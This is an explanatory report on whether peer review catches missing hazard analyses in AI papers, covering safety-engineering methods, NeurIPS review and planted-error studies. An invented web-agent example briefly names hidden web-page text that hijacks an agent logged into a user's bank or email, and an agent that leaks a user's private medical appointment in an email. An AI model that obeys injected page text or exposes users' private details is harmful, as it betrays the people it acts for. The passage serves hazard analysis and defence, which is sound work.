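# Can Peer Review Reliably Catch Missing Hazard Analysis in AI Research?

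## What is a hazard analysis, and when does an AI paper omit one?

In peer review, other researchers in the field assess a research paper before a journal or conference publishes it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the main venues are large annual conferences, where volunteer referees read the submissions and more senior reviewers use their opinions to decide which to accept. Referees have traditionally judged whether a paper is correct, original and clear. More recently, some researchers and organisations have proposed that referees also stop or correct papers whose authors have not examined the harm the work could do. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, made an early version of this proposal in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It urged conferences to add downstream consequences to their review criteria and to send riskier papers through a separate process.

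The proposal depends on referees noticing when a paper lacks a hazard analysis. In safety engineering, a hazard analysis is a structured account of how a piece of work could cause harm, how severe and likely the harm is, and what reduces it.

Hazard analysis uses terms more exactly than ordinary speech does. *System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard for military equipment and software, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event ending in death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Severity is the size of the consequences, graded on four levels from catastrophic (such as a death or a loss of $10 million or more) to negligible (no lost working day and a loss under $100,000). Likelihood ranges from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Risk combines severity and likelihood. For example, a critical hazard,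 one level below catastrophic, is high risk if it will occur several times in a system's life and medium risk if it is unlikely but possible.

A mitigation removes a hazard or lowers its severity or likelihood. The Department of Defense ranks mitigations from most to least effective: designing the hazard out, changing the design to reduce the hazard, adding a device that interrupts the accident, adding a warning, and writing procedures and training people. The department advises against relying on procedures and training alone for hazards in the two highest severity categories.

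These definitions cover accidents, but much of the worry about AI research concerns deliberate misuse. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard more broadly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. A loss is anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, including a leak of sensitive information. In the handbook's example, engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or the position of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. For an AI researcher, malicious users are likewise an outside condition that the researcher cannot control.

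Engineers use systematic methods to find hazards. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list what each part of a system has to do, how and why it could fail, and what would follow. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the process industries, brings specialists together under a trained leader. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) standardises a version in which the team takes the intended behaviour of each part and applies a series of guide words to it: no, more, less, reverse, other than, early, late. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses and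 works back. The analysts name the hazards, map who or what controls what, ask when each control action would be unsafe, and then look for reasons the unsafe action might happen anyway. STPA can therefore expose accidents in which every component works as specified, but analysts who want likelihoods must add them separately. Each method makes people examine parts of a system that nobody was worried about, which a paragraph of free reflection at the end of a paper does not.

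### Where the harm comes from

AI research can do harm while the experiment runs, when the authors release a model, data or code, and when they publish what they learned. Institutions have long experience overseeing only the experiment. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, note that institutional review boards, the committees that protect human subjects, deliberately avoid considering how findings might affect society, and that the law often requires this. A conference referee may be the first outsider to look for harm beyond the experiment itself.

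According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), once a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can be downloaded, nobody can recall all the copies or ensure that each one gets a safety update. The same report describes a growing consensus on judging such releases by marginal risk, meaning how much they add to what people can already do with existing tools.

A paper can also do harm without releasing a model, by teaching a method. This is usually called an information hazard. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) cites biological weapons as an area where some research should not happen at all because of what it would reveal.

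A referee's options depend on the source of harm. The experiment is usually over before anyone reviews the paper. If a release hasn't happened yet, a conference can ask the authors to restrict it. If the harm would come from knowledge in the paper, the options are to publish it, cut details or not publish.

### What an omission looks like

A paper omits a hazard analysis only if it should have included one, and many AI papers do not need one. Under the checklist guidelines in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), the inventor of a generic training algorithm does not have to mention that it could speed up the making of deepfakes. Another checklist item asks about safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "N/A", which means that the paper poses no such risks, according to the guidelines reproduced in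 *Build-and-Find* (2026). The answer alone does not show whether it is a correct finding or an omission, so the referee has to do a small hazard analysis of the paper to find out. A workable rule is that a paper omits a hazard analysis when the work could lead to serious harm in a specific, foreseeable way and the authors have not analyzed how.

Papers of this kind can go wrong by omitting the analysis, including only a token one, or including a real one that misses the main hazard. A token analysis discusses harm in words that would fit almost any paper. For example, the conference template text in *Tool-Genesis* (2026) offers authors a stock impact statement (a passage on the work's possible social consequences) for cases where those consequences are well established. The statement refers to many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". That may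 be accurate for a paper of convergence proofs.

Here is an invented paper where it would not be. The authors have trained a web agent, a language model that operates a browser by itself. It logs into the user's accounts, fills in forms, sends messages and pays for things. They tested it on 300 live websites and plan to release the weights, the code and 40,000 browsing sessions recorded by paid volunteers. The agent succeeds partly because a training trick gets it past the tests websites use to block bots.

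An adequate analysis would fit on one page. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to a much simpler agent, one that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. They list everyone with a stake in the agent and what each person values, name the loss that would violate each value, and ask which agent behaviour would cause it. In their main example, the agent causes harm without any attacker. It moves a work meeting to make room for the user's appointment at a sexual health clinic and reveals the private details in its email to colleagues. The same questions might produce the following page for the web agent, with invented grades on the military scales.

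| Source of harm | Hazard | Severity, likelihood | Risk | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Agent places orders or posts messages on live sites during tests | Negligible, probable | Medium | Test on copies of sites; block final submission on live ones |
| Release of data | Recorded sessions expose volunteers' names and passwords | Marginal, occasional | Medium | Record with invented accounts |
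| Release of model | Hidden text on a web page gives the agent new orders while it is logged into the user's bank or email | Critical, probable | High | Separate browser profile; software outside the model blocks payments and mail until the user confirms |
| Release of model | Fraudsters run thousands of copies | Critical, occasional | Serious | Offer hosted access with identity checks and rate limits; keep the weights back |
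| Publication | Readers copy the trick for passing bot tests | Marginal, occasional | Medium | Warn the makers of the tests first; leave out the recipe |

The authors would also need evidence that the mitigations work, such as how often hidden text still hijacked the agent with the blocks on. They should compare their agent with agents that anyone can already download. If they release the weights after all, they should admit that users can remove the safeguards. A sentence asking people to use the agent responsibly would be at the bottom of the military ranking, with procedures and training.

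If this paper has no hazard analysis, the referee reads a method, some results and a paragraph on slow page loading. Nothing in the text is wrong or prompts an objection, so the referee has to think to ask about hazards. A minute's search is then enough to confirm that the analysis is missing.

A token hazard analysis has the heading "Broader impact" and two sentences saying that web agents could be misused and that the community should develop them with care. A referee who checks only whether the section exists will mark the requirement as met. A quick test is to replace the system's name in the paragraph with another system's. If the paragraph reads just as well, it contains no analysis of the original system.

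In the version that misses the main hazard, the table lacks only the row about hidden text. Its grades and mitigations make it look careful, and the authors may well have been careful. To find the gap, the referee must know that web pages can carry instructions to agents, or must work through the system independently. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping system-level hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, partly because it is harder to see what is missing from a longer list.

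### From submission to decision

The referee's opinion is one input to a longer process. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, describes the process in its main-track handbook. Authors upload one anonymous PDF with up to nine pages of main text, followed by references, appendices and a checklist. Reviewers bid for papers, receive their assignments, and score each paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality. They also give an overall score from 1 to 6 and rate their own confidence.

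One question on the form is whether the authors have adequately addressed the work's limitations and potential negative societal impact. A reviewer who thinks they have can simply write "yes". A separate box, the ethics flag, sends the paper to ethics reviewers, whom the conference recruits to assess harm and research ethics. Ethics reviewers share their comments with everyone involved but cannot reject the paper.

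The area chair, a senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, then writes an initial summary of what the authors most need to answer. The authors reply in a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters per review. A discussion among the authors, reviewers and area chair follows, and then one that the authors cannot see. The authors cannot submit a revised paper during this period. If they left out a hazard analysis, they can sketch one in the rebuttal, but the recommendation is based on the original submission. The area chair decides the outcome with a senior area chair, and the program chairs, who run the conference, finalise it. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

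NeurIPS lets authors put their discussion of harm in the supplementary material, which reviewers do not have to read, so a reviewer can miss an analysis that exists. NeurIPS also lets authors post the paper publicly before the decision.

### Measuring what review catches

Suppose that a conference receives 1,000 papers, that 100 of them omit a hazard analysis they needed, and that someone knows which ones. These numbers are invented.

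| | Paper has the omission | Paper does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review flags it | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Review does not flag it | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all submissions that have the fault, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of papers with the fault that reviewers flag, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of papers without the fault that reviewers do not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%.

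The share of flags that are correct depends on how common the omission is. In the table, 60 of the 150 flags are correct, or 40%. If only 10 of the 1,000 papers had the omission, equally skilled referees would catch 6 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so about one flag in eighteen would be correct. Severe hazards are presumably rare among AI papers, so a safety gate would be closer to the second case.

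Usually nobody knows which papers have the fault, and researchers compare two judges with each other instead. Imagine that the columns of the table show the verdicts of a second panel, which flags 100 papers, 60 of them in common with the first. The panels agree on 870 papers of 1,000, which sounds impressive. But two panels that flag 15% and 10% of papers at random would agree 78% of the time, mostly by leaving the same papers alone. Kappa corrects for this:

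kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.41

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. A high kappa does not show that the judges are right, since two panels that miss the same problems can still agree closely.

The sensitivity of one referee also differs from that of the whole review process. If three referees each have an independent 30% chance of noticing an omission, at least one will notice it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Referees from the same subfield probably overlook the same things, which lowers the figure. Someone must also act on the warning. If that happens half the time, the process stops 33% of the faulty papers rather than 66%. False alarms also add up, since three independent referees who each wrongly flag 5% of sound papers will together flag about 14% of them.

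A gate is a step that work must pass before it goes ahead or appears in print, and "reliably" has to refer to its final decisions on papers with severe hazards. An average over all omissions could look good while the dangerous ones got through. If 20 of 10,000 submissions had a severe unanalysed hazard, a sensitivity of 60% would let 8 of them pass and 95% would let 1 pass, and even one release of downloadable weights may be too many. At 90% specificity the conference would also have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate, and at 99% about 100. Different panels must also reach the same verdict, since authors can resubmit elsewhere. If each venue independently has a 60% chance of stopping a paper, the paper has a 78% chance of acceptance somewhere in three attempts. A reliable gate would stop nearly every paper with a severe unexamined hazard before the authors released anything, whichever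 of the three faults the paper had and whichever panel read it, and would raise few enough false alarms for people to check each one properly.

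## How many deliberately planted errors do referees find?

To measure referees' sensitivity, researchers have to know in advance which papers have the fault. In a planted-error study, they know because they create the faults themselves. They take an existing manuscript or invent one, insert faults, send it to a journal's referees and count how many of the faults each report mentions.

The best-known studies of planted errors come from medical journals, and the manuscript usually reports a randomised controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides who gets the treatment. This makes the test fairly easy, because medical researchers largely agree on what a trial report must contain, including how the authors assigned people to groups and how they worked out the number of people they needed. A referee looking for a missing hazard analysis in an AI paper has much less agreed guidance to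 check it against.

### Three experiments at medical journals

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a manuscript about an invented trial in which intravenous propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript and sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of these, 203 returned a review and 199 recommended a decision.

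| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

On average, the 199 reviewers found about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. Of these reviewers, 68% missed a basic fault, which was that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

Reviewers who found more errors gave harsher verdicts. They may have recommended rejection because of the errors, or they may have disliked the paper early and then looked for reasons to reject it. The figures fit both explanations. The 15 reviewers who wanted to accept the paper left more than four fifths of its major errors out of their reports, so an editor relying on one of them would have had little warning of the paper's problems.

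In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested whether anonymity changes how well reviewers do their work. They introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted. They then divided 420 reviewers at random into five groups and invited them to review it. Some groups could see the authors' names and others could not, and some had to sign their reports. The fifth group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know they were part of a study.

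The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The group averages ran from 1.7 to 2.1, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Godlee and colleagues pooled the fifth group with the group that differed from it only in knowing about the study, and the pooled average was 1.9. So there is no sign that the counts were low because reviewers knew the paper was a test and made less effort.

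*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger experiment at the same journal. The researchers chose three published trials about ways of organising clinical work, a subject that most medical reviewers could follow. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. Just under half of the reviewers they considered agreed to take part. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, received the *BMJ*'s standard guidance and had three weeks for each paper. They were not paid.

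Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that the 607 reviewers in the trial found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. The reviewers did no better on the minor errors. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the weaknesses of established journals, reports that they found an average of 0.85 to 1.09 of the five minor errors.

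*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several studies), reports that reviewers in the untrained group spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper, so haste does not obviously explain the missed errors. Reviewers varied widely in how many errors they found. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, a 2026 paper on CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, cites an experiment with nine planted errors in which reviewers found three on average and nearly 25% found one or none.

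The later averages also somewhat overstate how well reviewers perform, because the weaker ones tended to drop out. Those who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

### Nine chances or one

Most of Schroter's reviewers missed most of the errors but still recommended rejecting the first paper, which Schroter and colleagues considered the most appropriate response to papers this bad. Rejection was recommended by 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial and 58% of those who later dropped out. One could conclude that peer review works better than the error counts suggest, since a referee who finds two fatal flaws out of nine can still stop the paper.

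That defence is reasonable for a paper with nine major errors, but it doesn't help with one whose only fault is a missing hazard analysis. In Godlee's study, a reviewer had an 84% chance of commenting on at least one of the eight weaknesses, but only about a 25% chance of commenting on any particular one. The lower figure is the better guide to a safety gate, which has to catch one particular fault in a paper that may otherwise be excellent.

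The same results suggest that some referees are more likely to miss weaknesses than others. If every referee had an independent 25% chance of reporting each weakness, about 10% of them would have reported none of the eight (0.75^8), but 16% reported none. Some referees presumably read less carefully than others or wrote shorter reports. A conference that assigns three referees to a paper therefore can't assume that each will catch an average share of its weaknesses.

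### Which errors they found

Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. Randomisation is biased when something other than chance decides who goes into which group. For example, if a trial assigns patients by the day of the week, a doctor could steer a patient into the preferred group. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

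Those figures limit how often reviewers could have reported the other errors. On the first paper, between 58% and 70% of reviewers recommended rejection, so between 35% and 82% of all reviewers must have reported the biased randomisation. On average, then, between 22% and 28% of reviewers reported each of the other eight major errors.

Some of the planted errors were omissions. The damaged papers lacked a proper justification for the study and a calculation of the sample size, which is the number of participants a trial needs to detect an effect of a given size. A reader can't find either fault by spotting a wrong sentence, whereas the biased randomisation was described in the methods section, where anyone who knew what good randomisation looks like could see it.

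Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch most serious faults, especially those "concerned with the context of study". A missing justification and a missing hazard analysis are both faults of this kind. A hazard analysis concerns the reasons for doing the work and its effects on other people, and a referee can check every equation in the paper without considering either.

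Biased randomisation is also more important and more familiar than the other errors, so this comparison does not show that reviewers overlook absences because they are absences. Biased randomisation can invalidate a whole trial, and anyone who learns to appraise trials learns to look for it. A reviewer might notice that the sample size calculation was missing and decide that it hardly mattered in a trial whose groups were not comparable anyway.

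A fair test would compare errors and omissions on the same subject. Researchers could corrupt the paragraph on randomisation in one version of the manuscript, delete it from another and assign the versions to reviewers at random. Schroter's reviewers all saw the same set of errors, so their results can't separate the effect of absence from the effect of subject. Omissions that authors made themselves in real manuscripts provide more direct evidence.

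### What training changed

Schroter's trial mainly tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full day of teaching on what *BMJ* editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received similar material by post for self-study, and a control group received no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

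| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in paper 2 (of nine) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in paper 3 (of nine) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting paper 2 | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, the trained reviewers found roughly one more error than the untrained ones. The self-taught group found 35% of the major errors and the control group 24%. That is a real gain, so Houghton's summary that training brought no significant improvement is too sweeping. But the gain had shrunk by the third paper, and the differences were no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues had adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance.

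Even in the best result after training, reviewers missed nearly two thirds of the major errors, although they had been trained in the skill that the test measured. After the workshops, 81% of the reviewers predicted that their reviews would improve. Two editors also scored each review for general quality on a five-point scale. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the control group, less than the 0.4-point difference that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter to an editor.

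The 2016 meta-analysis combined this trial with three from *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that tested feedback, mentoring and training. Together the four trials covered 616 reviewers and showed no effect on the quality of reports. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the trials disagreed with one another and all four had a high risk of bias from reviewers dropping out. None tested a long course. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier observational research that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviewing, but people who chose a year of statistics may already have been more careful readers.

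On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, against 76% of the control group, and the gap was about as wide on the third. Rejection was the right verdict for both papers, but all three papers in the trial were bad, so the trial can't show whether the training made reviewers more accurate or only more severe. If trained reviewers would also have rejected a larger share of sound papers, the training raised sensitivity but lowered specificity.

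### Fewer errors reported when the results are good

The manuscripts so far had so many faults that a careful reader might have become suspicious after a page or two. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) wrote a better one, a fabricated trial in two versions that differed only in whether the main finding showed a difference between treatments. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, reports that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assessed one version. Science News' *Journal bias* adds that the researchers put five errors in each version, subtle enough to require careful reading by a trained reviewer.

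Reviewers found few of the planted errors. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that they found an average of 0.85 of the five errors (17%) in the version reporting no difference and 0.41 (8%) in the positive version. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although the two sections were identical, and were more likely to recommend that version for publication.

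Reviewers who like a result seem to look less hard at how it was obtained. Most AI papers report that a new method beats the old ones on some test. If AI referees behave like the orthopaedic surgeons, an impressive result could make them less likely to notice a missing hazard analysis, and the most capable systems would get the least scrutiny. No one has shown that this happens with hazards. A strong result might instead make referees more careful, since they have more reason to worry about a system that works.

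Emerson's manuscript was a competent paper with a few hidden faults, which in one way makes it the closest of these to the case that matters for a safety gate. It also had the lowest detection rates.

### How far to trust the counts

All these experiments count what reviewers wrote down, which may be less than what they noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care health sciences at Oxford, makes this objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She recalls receiving a *BMJ* manuscript with eight planted errors and not knowing that it was a test, which suggests that she was in Godlee's fifth group. She told the editors that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listed three of the flaws, and offered a fuller list. The editors never asked for it. She believes that many other reviewers would have responded as she did.

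Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers in their trial may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn the paper. The percentages therefore depend partly on how many errors the researchers chose to plant. Godlee's reviewers mentioned about two weaknesses out of eight. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that cites another test, in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Their detection rate of 5% is far lower than that of Godlee's reviewers, but it also amounts to about two discrepancies.

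Stopping early can't account for everything, however. A reviewer who has decided to reject a paper can leave faults out of the report, but one who recommends acceptance should mention at least the serious ones. If stopping early were the main cause of the low counts, the reviewers who rejected the papers should have listed fewer errors than the others, but in both Baxt's and Schroter's results they listed more. Emerson's reviewers also reported the fewest errors in the version they most wanted to publish. Reviewers who favored publication either did not see the faults they left out or did not think them worth mentioning, and either way the editor would not have learned of them.

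When peer review is used as a gate, the right count is the number of faults referees mention, because an area chair can act only on what is in the reviews. Whether referees failed to notice a fault or noticed it and didn't mention it matters more to anyone trying to raise that number. Referees who notice a missing hazard analysis but consider it unimportant might report it if the review form included a direct question about it, while those who don't realize the work is hazardous would need some other kind of help.

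The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the counts. *BMJ* reviewers do not normally see papers as bad as Schroter's. Some reviewers discovered through literature searches that the manuscripts came from published articles. A few of those assumed that the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them and searched harder for errors. Reviewers who know that they are being studied may try harder than usual, or less hard because no real decision depends on them.

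The evidence is also more limited than the number of reviewers suggests, because the four experiments' roughly 2,000 reports covered only six manuscripts, counting Emerson's two versions as one. The researchers chose which errors to plant and how obvious to make them, and different choices could have changed the averages considerably. The results are more convincing together than individually, because different teams planted different errors in different papers over more than a decade, and in every experiment the average reviewer reported fewer than half of them.

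These researchers also did not measure false alarms. Every manuscript had faults, and the scorers counted only the planted ones, so mistaken complaints did not lower a reviewer's score. The experiments therefore give some idea of sensitivity but none of specificity, which matters just as much for a hazard gate.

The counts are also per referee, while a conference collects several reviews of each paper. Extra referees mostly help catch faults that are easy to see.

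An average detection rate can hide large differences between errors. As an invented example, suppose that each referee has a 55% chance of reporting any given error in one half of a paper's errors and a 5% chance for the other half, which averages 30%. Three referees working independently would catch about 91% of the first half and 14% of the second, or 53% overall. Applying the 30% average to every error would predict 66%. A missing hazard analysis could easily be among the errors that referees rarely report.

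It is uncertain how well these results carry over to computer science. Recent planted-error tests in other fields have often used software as the referee. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers for AI systems to find, and *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes a similar test of language models on 13 computer science papers. The usual estimate for human referees still comes from experiments like the ones above. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of automated research, reports that human referees find between a quarter and a third of inserted errors and that training helps little.

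AI referees might do better than the *BMJ*'s reviewers on faults within their own specialism, such as an unfair comparison between two models, because they run the same kinds of experiment themselves. There is less reason to expect them to do better on hazards. The *BMJ*'s reviewers were looking for faults they had been trained to recognise, in a type of study they knew well, whereas many AI referees have never written or read a hazard analysis.

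## Are missing analyses harder to notice than wrong ones?

Researchers have studied real manuscripts by identifying what the authors left out and checking whether any referee asked for it. A low detection rate in these studies does not by itself show that omissions are harder to notice than errors, because referees also overlook many wrong statements.

### What authors add after review

Some medical journals publish every version of a paper with the referees' comments. Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, used these records to check the first and final versions of 93 trial reports in BioMed Central journals against items from the CONSORT guideline, which the journals endorsed. The typical paper had two referees and went through two rounds of review.

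| Item | Papers lacking it at submission | Papers that had added it by the final version | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| How the researchers produced the random sequence | 46 | 11 | 24% |
| Sample size calculation | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Whether participants and staff knew who got which treatment | 57 | 11 | 19% |
| How the researchers hid the next assignment from staff enrolling patients | 59 | 9 | 15% |
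| Important harms | 62 | 2 | 3% |
| Details of the trial protocol | 85 | 1 | 1% |

The harms row is the closest to a missing hazard analysis, and its result is nearly the worst. This may be partly because 35 of the 93 trials tested counselling or lifestyle changes, and referees may not expect these to have side effects. But when a paper doesn't mention harms, readers can't tell whether the researchers looked and found none or never looked. An unexplained "N/A" on an AI conference checklist creates the same problem.

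Registration did best, but referees mentioned it in only 11 papers and 22 papers added it, so at least half of the additions had some other cause. Editors' comments were mostly not public, but someone at the journal probably asked for a registration number as a matter of routine.

Most omissions seem to have survived because no referee asked about them. When referees commented on randomisation or blinding in 29 papers, the authors improved the text in 27. But 41 papers lacked a sample size calculation, and referees pointed this out in only 13. Seven of those 13 sets of authors supplied the calculation, and the other six either ignored the comment or admitted that they had never done one. Two other sets of authors, asked to justify a calculation they had reported, deleted it. A missing paragraph sometimes means that the work was never done, and rewriting the paper during review can't fix that.

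Referees in this sample did notice some omissions. They asked for additional analyses in 20 papers, and in 15 of these the authors added unplanned ones, which Hopewell and colleagues judged to have made the reporting worse. So referees can notice an omission when they are curious about what is missing. They were much less likely to ask for the dull items the guideline requires.

All 93 papers were eventually published, so the sample excludes any that a journal rejected because referees noticed an omission. The figures may therefore understate what referees notice, but they still describe what got through review.

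More selective journals have the same problem. In *Do reviewers and editors detect inadequate descriptions of treatments?*, Schroter, Glasziou and Heneghan (2008) examined 51 consecutive trials from the *BMJ* in 2006 and found that 57% did not describe the treatment well enough for a clinician to repeat it. The order and timing of the procedures were unclear in 53%, and the materials, such as leaflets or training manuals, in 43%. Only 6% were unclear about where the treatment took place. Referees and editors had missed most of the problems, although authors fixed about two thirds of those that were raised.

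These gaps are easy to miss. A doctor who reads that patients received "six sessions of physiotherapy" already has an idea of what physiotherapy involves, and nothing in the sentence looks wrong. The doctor discovers what is missing only when trying to deliver the treatment.

### Referees against novices with a tool

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to measuring how well referees notice omissions. The researchers collected the original submissions of 119 randomised trials that 24 medical journals later published, along with every first-round referee report. They then compared what the referees had noticed with what complete beginners noticed with help.

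The beginners were 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never refereed a trial. Each took an online training module and then assessed one manuscript, which they were told to spend no more than 30 minutes on. They used COBPeer, an online form that breaks eight of the most important CONSORT items into bullet points stating exactly what authors should report. The beginners answered yes or no for each point, and a single "no" made the item incomplete. They also compared the trial's primary outcome, the main result it set out to measure, with the one in the public trial register and said whether the authors had switched it.

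Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers (researchers who find and combine all the trials on a question) assessed the same manuscripts to establish the right answers. They were told to call an item incomplete only if the gap would be a real barrier to using the trial in a systematic review.

The novices worked alone, but each manuscript had 2.5 ordinary referees on average, and Chauvin and colleagues pooled those referees' reports. If any referee raised a concern about an item, the whole panel got credit for flagging it, even if another referee had called the reporting adequate.

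| Item | Manuscripts with incomplete reporting | Usual review: sensitivity / specificity | Novice with tool: sensitivity / specificity | Novices' score in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 18 of 119 | 11.1% / 88.1% | 88.9% / 95.1% | 100% |
| Random sequence | 38 of 119 | 34.2% / 76.5% | 76.3% / 85.2% | 92% |
| Hiding of assignments | 62 of 119 | 8.1% / 87.7% | 82.3% / 71.9% | 78% |
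| Participant flow (who entered, left and was analysed) | 39 of 119 | 17.9% / 78.8% | 92.3% / 21.3% | 32% |
| Harms | 71 of 119 | 9.9% / 75.0% | 97.2% / 8.3% | 41% |
| All eight CONSORT items | 385 of 952 | 20% / 77% | 86% / 61% | – |

Across the eight items, the usual panel flagged one in five of the incomplete ones, while a single novice flagged more than four in five. The study's main measure was how many of the nine judgements were right for each manuscript. Novices averaged 6.39 and the referees 5.03.

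The referees' score is worse than it looks. Of the 1,071 judgements in the study, 650 concerned something that was in order, so a panel that never raised a concern would have averaged 5.46. Referees' complaints about reporting were right 38% of the time, and 39% of all the items were faulty, so an item that drew a complaint was about as likely to be incomplete as one picked at random. Referees may have been asking for details that interested them but that a systematic reviewer didn't need.

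The comparison is unfair to the referees in some ways. Nobody had asked them to check these items, and they had the rest of the paper to judge. The novices had only this task, were trained for it, used a form that named every item, and knew they were in a study. The 20% therefore measures what referees report unprompted, rather than what they could find if asked. That is still the relevant figure for a conference whose review form doesn't ask specifically about hazards. Trials that put checklists into live review are better evidence of what prompting adds.

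The results for switched outcomes are the most direct evidence on whether problems are hard to notice because something is absent. A switched outcome is a wrong statement rather than a missing one, because the paper names a main outcome other than the registered one. Yet the usual panels caught only 4 of 36 switches (11%), no better than they did on harms. Nothing in the manuscript looks wrong, so a referee can find the switch only by checking the register.

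Whether reviewers notice a fault seems to depend on whether it is visible in the paper itself. The biased randomisation that *BMJ* referees so often reported was visible in the methods section. To notice a switched outcome or a missing analysis, a reader has to compare the paper with something outside it, such as a register, a guideline or a mental list of what the paper should contain. Nearly all omissions are this hard to catch, as are some wrong statements.

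### Checking that something is there and judging whether it is enough

The novices were excellent at checking registration but could not reliably distinguish adequate from inadequate harms reporting. They flagged 69 of the 71 manuscripts with inadequate harms reporting, but also 44 of the 48 with adequate reporting, so sending every author the same letter about harms would have worked about as well as using the tool.

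Registration is a question of presence. Either the paper gives a registration number or it doesn't, and every novice answered every practice question about it correctly. Harms are a question of adequacy. CONSORT asks for all important harms, so the reader has to decide which harms matter in this trial and whether the authors have said enough about them. In training, novices got all the bullet points right in only 41% of the practice extracts on harms. The pattern across the table is similar, with high specificity for the items that novices found easy in training and low specificity for participant flow and harms. (Blinding, which the table leaves out, is an exception. Novices scored 45% in training but reached a specificity of 76.5%.)

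The scoring rule also contributed to the false alarms. One missing detail about side effects made the item incomplete on the form, while the systematic reviewers could decide that the detail didn't matter, so even a novice who followed the instructions perfectly would have raised some. Chauvin and colleagues asked the systematic reviewers to recheck 372 supposed false alarms from both arms, and the reviewers changed their minds about only eight, so careless marking does not explain the result. A better form might give some bullet points more weight than others, but someone would then have to judge which points matter for each paper, and the form was supposed to make that unnecessary.

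When a fault is rare, the two kinds of check differ greatly in how many papers they flag wrongly. Suppose again that 20 of 10,000 AI submissions contain a severe hazard that their authors have not analysed. A check as accurate as the novices' registration check would flag about 18 of them, along with about 500 other papers. A check as accurate as their harms check would flag 19, along with more than 9,100 others.

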